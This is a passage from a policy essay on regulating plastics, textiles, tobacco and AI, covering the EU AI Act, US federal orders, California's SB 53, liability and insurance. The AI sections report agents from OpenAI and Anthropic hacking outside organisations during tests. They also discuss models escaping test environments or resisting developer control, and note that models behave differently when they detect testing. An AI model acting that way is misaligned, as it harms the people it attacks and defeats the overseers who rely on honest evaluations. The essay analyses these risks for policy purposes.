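The climate benefit is uncertain too. The European Commission says the destroyed textiles account for about 5.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but that figure is the top of a very wide range. Giving a coat away saves emissions only if the person who gets it would otherwise have bought a new one.

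Blumine asks who will check that companies obey. The Commission leaves this to national authorities. Someone from a repair café in Galway commented under the article that half of their last batch of unsaleable stock from a charity shop was new clothes that somebody had deliberately slashed. That was in May, before the ban, but an inspector who looked only at incinerators would miss such clothes.

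The disclosure rules that accompany the ban may be more useful than the ban itself. Large companies already have to publish how much unsold stock they discard, and from February 2027 they must use a standard format. Researchers have so far had to estimate these quantities because few companies reported them. With several years of comparable figures, a government could see which firms regularly order too much and set a charge accordingly.

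### The dispute over capping plastic

A cap on plastic production would limit output directly. Countries began work on a plastics treaty in 2022 and meant to finish within two years, but they still disagree about whether it should limit production at all. The chair of the talks resigned in October 2025, and delegates elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him the following February (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026*, 2026). Cordano has since worked mainly through informal meetings. The heads of delegations met in Nairobi in the summer, and IISD (2026), a research institute that follows such talks, reported that they would meet again in Bangkok in September. Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and Cordano thinks they could succeed (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026).

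His latest draft has angered environmental groups. According to *A Gut Punch*, a statement from the American charity Ocean Conservancy, the draft says that the treaty "does not apply to hydrocarbons and their derivatives", or to the production of raw plastic. Some of the words are in square brackets because delegates have yet to agree on them. Depending on which words they keep, the treaty would exclude either the production of raw plastic entirely or only limits on the amount produced. They could also delete the whole passage.

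About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address the growth of production, and the EU has said it can't accept one that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report published by KSL on 5 December 2026. Juan Carlos Monterrey, Panama's former negotiator, told the agency that "we cannot end pollution while refusing to address its source". The industry has warned that caps could raise costs. Its associations said in a statement reported by the trade magazine Resource Recycling (2024) that the treaty should concentrate on mismanaged waste, which they called the main cause of plastic pollution.

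The industry has a point about litter, because a cap treats a syringe that a hospital disposes of safely the same as a bag that ends up in a river. But better waste collection does nothing for people who breathe fumes from plastics factories, and little for people exposed to harmful additives while using a product. Banning those additives would protect users better than either a cap or better waste collection. Cordano's draft includes an option to phase out products that contain chemicals of concern, which the industry also opposes.

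A cap can also be profitable for the firms it restricts. In the worked example, a cap of 50 units would reduce output as much as the $30 tax and again raise the price to $50, but the firms would keep the $1,500 unless the government auctioned the right to produce. Producers that plan to expand have the most to lose from a cap, which helps explain why oil states that want to turn more of their oil into plastic oppose it so firmly.

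### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for products such as hiring software and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) objects that the Act doesn't directly confront the risk of human extinction. No article is about extinction, but the duty to reduce large-scale risks is broad, and the Act's preamble mentions problems with controlling a model among these risks.

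The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

Its first cases may concern AI agents that hacked other organisations during tests in the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and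 was still assessing the replies.

Any case will depend heavily on when the Act starts to apply. The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether it covered these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the companies may still have broken the law by failing to assess the risks of their own research. If the sceptical lawyers are right, a developer could be fined if its model breaks into a company the week after release, but not the week before.

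An exemption for research makes sense for most products, because testing a new plastic in a laboratory rarely hurts anyone outside it. But an AI model that can get out of its test environment could harm people outside the laboratory. The most powerful models may also stay inside the company for months, as some at OpenAI and Anthropic have, and a rule that begins at release would not cover them during that time.

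### What Washington has done since June

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The National Security Agency uses secret tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the scheme covers it. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence.

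On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had little freedom to refuse. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system.

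The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary scheme in early August and declined to publish them. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the scheme covered, who had access to its rules, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent.) *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the campaign group Protect Democracy is trying to get the information.

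The American scheme reviews models before their release, as people who fear extinction would want, but it chooses which models to review by how well they can hack. Officials can measure hacking ability fairly easily by counting the systems a model breaks into. It is much harder to test whether a model would resist its developer's control, and a model could be dangerous in that way without being an especially good hacker.

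The legal basis is weak as well. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully make a licence compulsory unless an existing law or a new act of Congress authorised it. Export controls rest on an act of Congress, but they are meant to limit what foreigners can obtain, so they are an odd tool for deciding whether Americans can use a model safely.

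Congress has been considering several replacements. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Tech Policy Press reports that another bill would require independent audits and security tests, and that a third would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

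### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill in September 2024. The law's main duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Fifty deaths is far from extinction, but a precaution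 against a model's escape may reduce the risk of both.

The state can't block a release under this law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company as rich as Anthropic. The published plans and incident reports probably matter more, because they let outsiders see when a company has broken its own promises, and a victim's lawyers could use them in court.

The law's future is uncertain. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to override or penalise state rules on AI that he considered burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps the administration took. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one. The Senate draft would do so, and a House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

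### Where lawsuits work

Governments can also let people sue for harm after it happens, so officials don't have to predict it. Companies that expect to pay for the damage they cause have a reason to prevent it, but this works only if they can pay.

Take an AI company with assets of $500 billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

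But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is only

0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

Suppose a company could remove the risk for $2 billion. The precaution would be worth $10 billion to society as a whole, but it would save the company only $0.5 billion.

A company can expect to pay no damages for causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Its owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But each owner is risking only their own life and perhaps their family's, while the danger extends to 8.3 billion people.

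A steel mill that had the same assets and did $10 billion of harm a year could pay for all of it and stay in business. With present harms, the difficulty is more often proving the cause. In many courts, a victim has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. In the earlier example of a town where smoking triples the risk of dying from a disease, 60 smokers die of it, and 20 of them would have died of it anyway. Each death has a two in three chance of being due to smoking, so the family could win. If polluted air raises the risk of a disease by only a fifth, the chance that it caused any one victim's illness is one in six. Every family would lose, even in a city where the air killed thousands. A pollution tax avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the victims.

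Lawsuits work best for present harm when one company clearly injured particular people. They also work for small AI accidents, such as a break-in during a test. Some legal scholars want courts to award extra damages when such an accident could easily have been much worse. In the example, the company does not pay for $9.5 billion of expected harm. If it also has a 10 per cent chance of a small accident from the same carelessness, the extra damages for that accident would have to be $95 billion to cover this. The company could afford that, but it is hard to imagine a judge ordering it for a break-in that did little damage. The method also works only if a small accident happens first.

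### Rules that would help with both

Compulsory insurance deals with part of the payment problem. If the AI company had to carry enough insurance to raise the sum available to victims to $1 trillion, the expected bill would double to $1 billion. That is still a tenth of the expected harm, and insurers would struggle to cover so much. Inspections by insurers might be more useful than the payout, since an insurer that could lose billions will want to see how the company tests its models, just as an insurer of chemical plants has reason to check for leaks. Nobody can usefully insure against extinction, but insurance could make companies more careful about the smaller failures that might lead to it.

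Disclosure helps regulators address both harms because companies usually know more than regulators about the dangers of their own products, as tobacco companies did about cancer. AI developers likewise know how their unreleased models behave, which outsiders mostly can't see. Publishing everything would be a mistake, since a terrorist could learn from a report on how a model helped design a pathogen, but a developer can give such details to a regulator in confidence.

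Companies can also leave the worst out of their reports, so employees need to be able to correct them. The people who told Mills about unsafe models at Anthropic and OpenAI did so anonymously. California's law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. A general law could give the same protection to a chemist who reports a toxic additive. It should cover dangers that are not yet illegal, because an employee may see a new risk years before legislators do.

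The law could require directors to look for such dangers themselves. American directors are already allowed to consider the public's interests, within limits, but a duty would be stronger. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar duty could require an AI company's board to receive reports of every escape from a test environment, and a clothing company's board to see how much stock goes unsold.

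The Blue Bell case also shows the limits of this approach. Directors owe the duty to the company, so shareholders can sue when carelessness costs the company money. Selling cigarettes legally makes money, so shareholders will not win a case over the harm it does to others. To address that harm, the law would have to give directors a duty to people outside the company or, more simply, tax cigarettes.

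### Rules that conflict

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together. Suppose three developers each think a six-month pause would be wise, but only if the other two pause as well. If they agree to pause, they risk prosecution, because competition authorities exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. A government could order the pause or exempt the agreement from competition law. But the exemption might also protect a deal to keep prices high or shut out a new rival, and critics such as Gebru already accuse AI companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves.

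Someone who worries mainly about corporate power will want more competition among AI companies, which would make a joint pause harder to arrange. There is a milder version of the same conflict in polluting industries. If all the firms in the worked example formed a cartel, they would cut output to near the best level, as the monopolist does. A tax would achieve the same reduction without giving the firms the cartel's profit, so governments don't need to tolerate cartels to reduce smoke. A tax on AI models is less promising as a substitute for a pause, because nobody knows the expected harm from a given model well enough to set the rate.

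Limits on data centres would reduce pollution and slow AI down, but they are poorly targeted at the risk of extinction. A company that trained a dangerous model by running 200 megawatts of equipment for 100 days would use about half a terawatt-hour, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the electricity that all data centres used in 2024. A country could therefore cut its data centres' electricity use substantially without affecting the most dangerous training, and stopping that training would hardly reduce pollution.

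The two aims can require opposite things. A regulator who wants to monitor powerful models would prefer a few very large data centres with inspectors in them, while people who live near a large data centre usually want it smaller or somewhere else. If one country imposes strict limits, companies may build in another with dirtier electricity and no inspectors, which is worse for both aims.

Legislators have limited time, but tobacco and AI bills mostly go through different committees, and there is little evidence that concern about extinction has crowded out concern about present harm. The terms of a bill may matter more than competition for legislators' time. According to Druzin and colleagues, state AI laws mostly cover subjects such as privacy, faked images and discrimination. If Congress passed the Senate draft, it would gain the power to stop dangerous models but might cancel many of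 those state protections in the same vote. Someone who had lost a job to a biased hiring program could then lose legal protection because of a law meant to prevent extinction. Congress could avoid this by overriding only the state laws that deal with catastrophic risk.

### Acting too early or too late

Opponents of strict AI rules say governments would be restricting a valuable technology based on speculation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It points to a proposal, which would need no new law, for developers to share new models with government testers a few weeks before release.

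People on the left share the fear about political power. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. It still wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Those safeguards answer much of the objection, though a court that takes six months to review a ban can do little for a company whose model is out of date by then.

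Others think the present rules are too weak. Just Security published a criticism of the June order on the grounds that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer who doesn't want to take part. A safety group told Roll Call that the House draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could do irreversible harm.

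The precautionary principle is a sound answer to people who want proof before doing anything, but it gives little help in choosing how strict a rule should be. More than two thirds of the chemicals that plastics can contain have no public hazard information, and a government that banned all of them as a precaution would take away many useful things. Regulators therefore also have to weigh what people would lose under a rule.

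A short delay does not cost very much. Suppose a new AI model would add 1 per cent to American output, which is a generous assumption. Holding it back for 30 days would cost about $25 billion. At $10 million a life, a review is worth that cost to Americans if it saves about 2,500 lives on average, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 130,000. The review would have to lower the risk by that much for every model it delayed, and a ten-year ban would need a far larger benefit.

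Dismissing a risk as speculative doesn't necessarily prevent government intervention. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion of June 2026 on officials who had not taken the danger seriously and so had hired no experts. PYMNTS, a business news site, quoted him as calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. If the government had prepared earlier, it might have imposed fewer restrictions.

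The harm from tobacco is well established, and the usual mistake is to act late. If a set of measures would eventually cut tobacco deaths by a tenth, each year of delay results in about 720,000 more deaths worldwide. The evidence on many plastic additives is much weaker, so a government that bans one may later find that the additive was harmless or that its replacement is worse.

One way to limit both mistakes with AI is to pass a law now that takes effect only when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying itself to outside computers. Companies whose models lacked these abilities would lose almost nothing, and officials would not have to wait for Congress once a dangerous model existed. However, the law would depend on accurate tests, and some models already behave differently when they detect that they are being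 tested.
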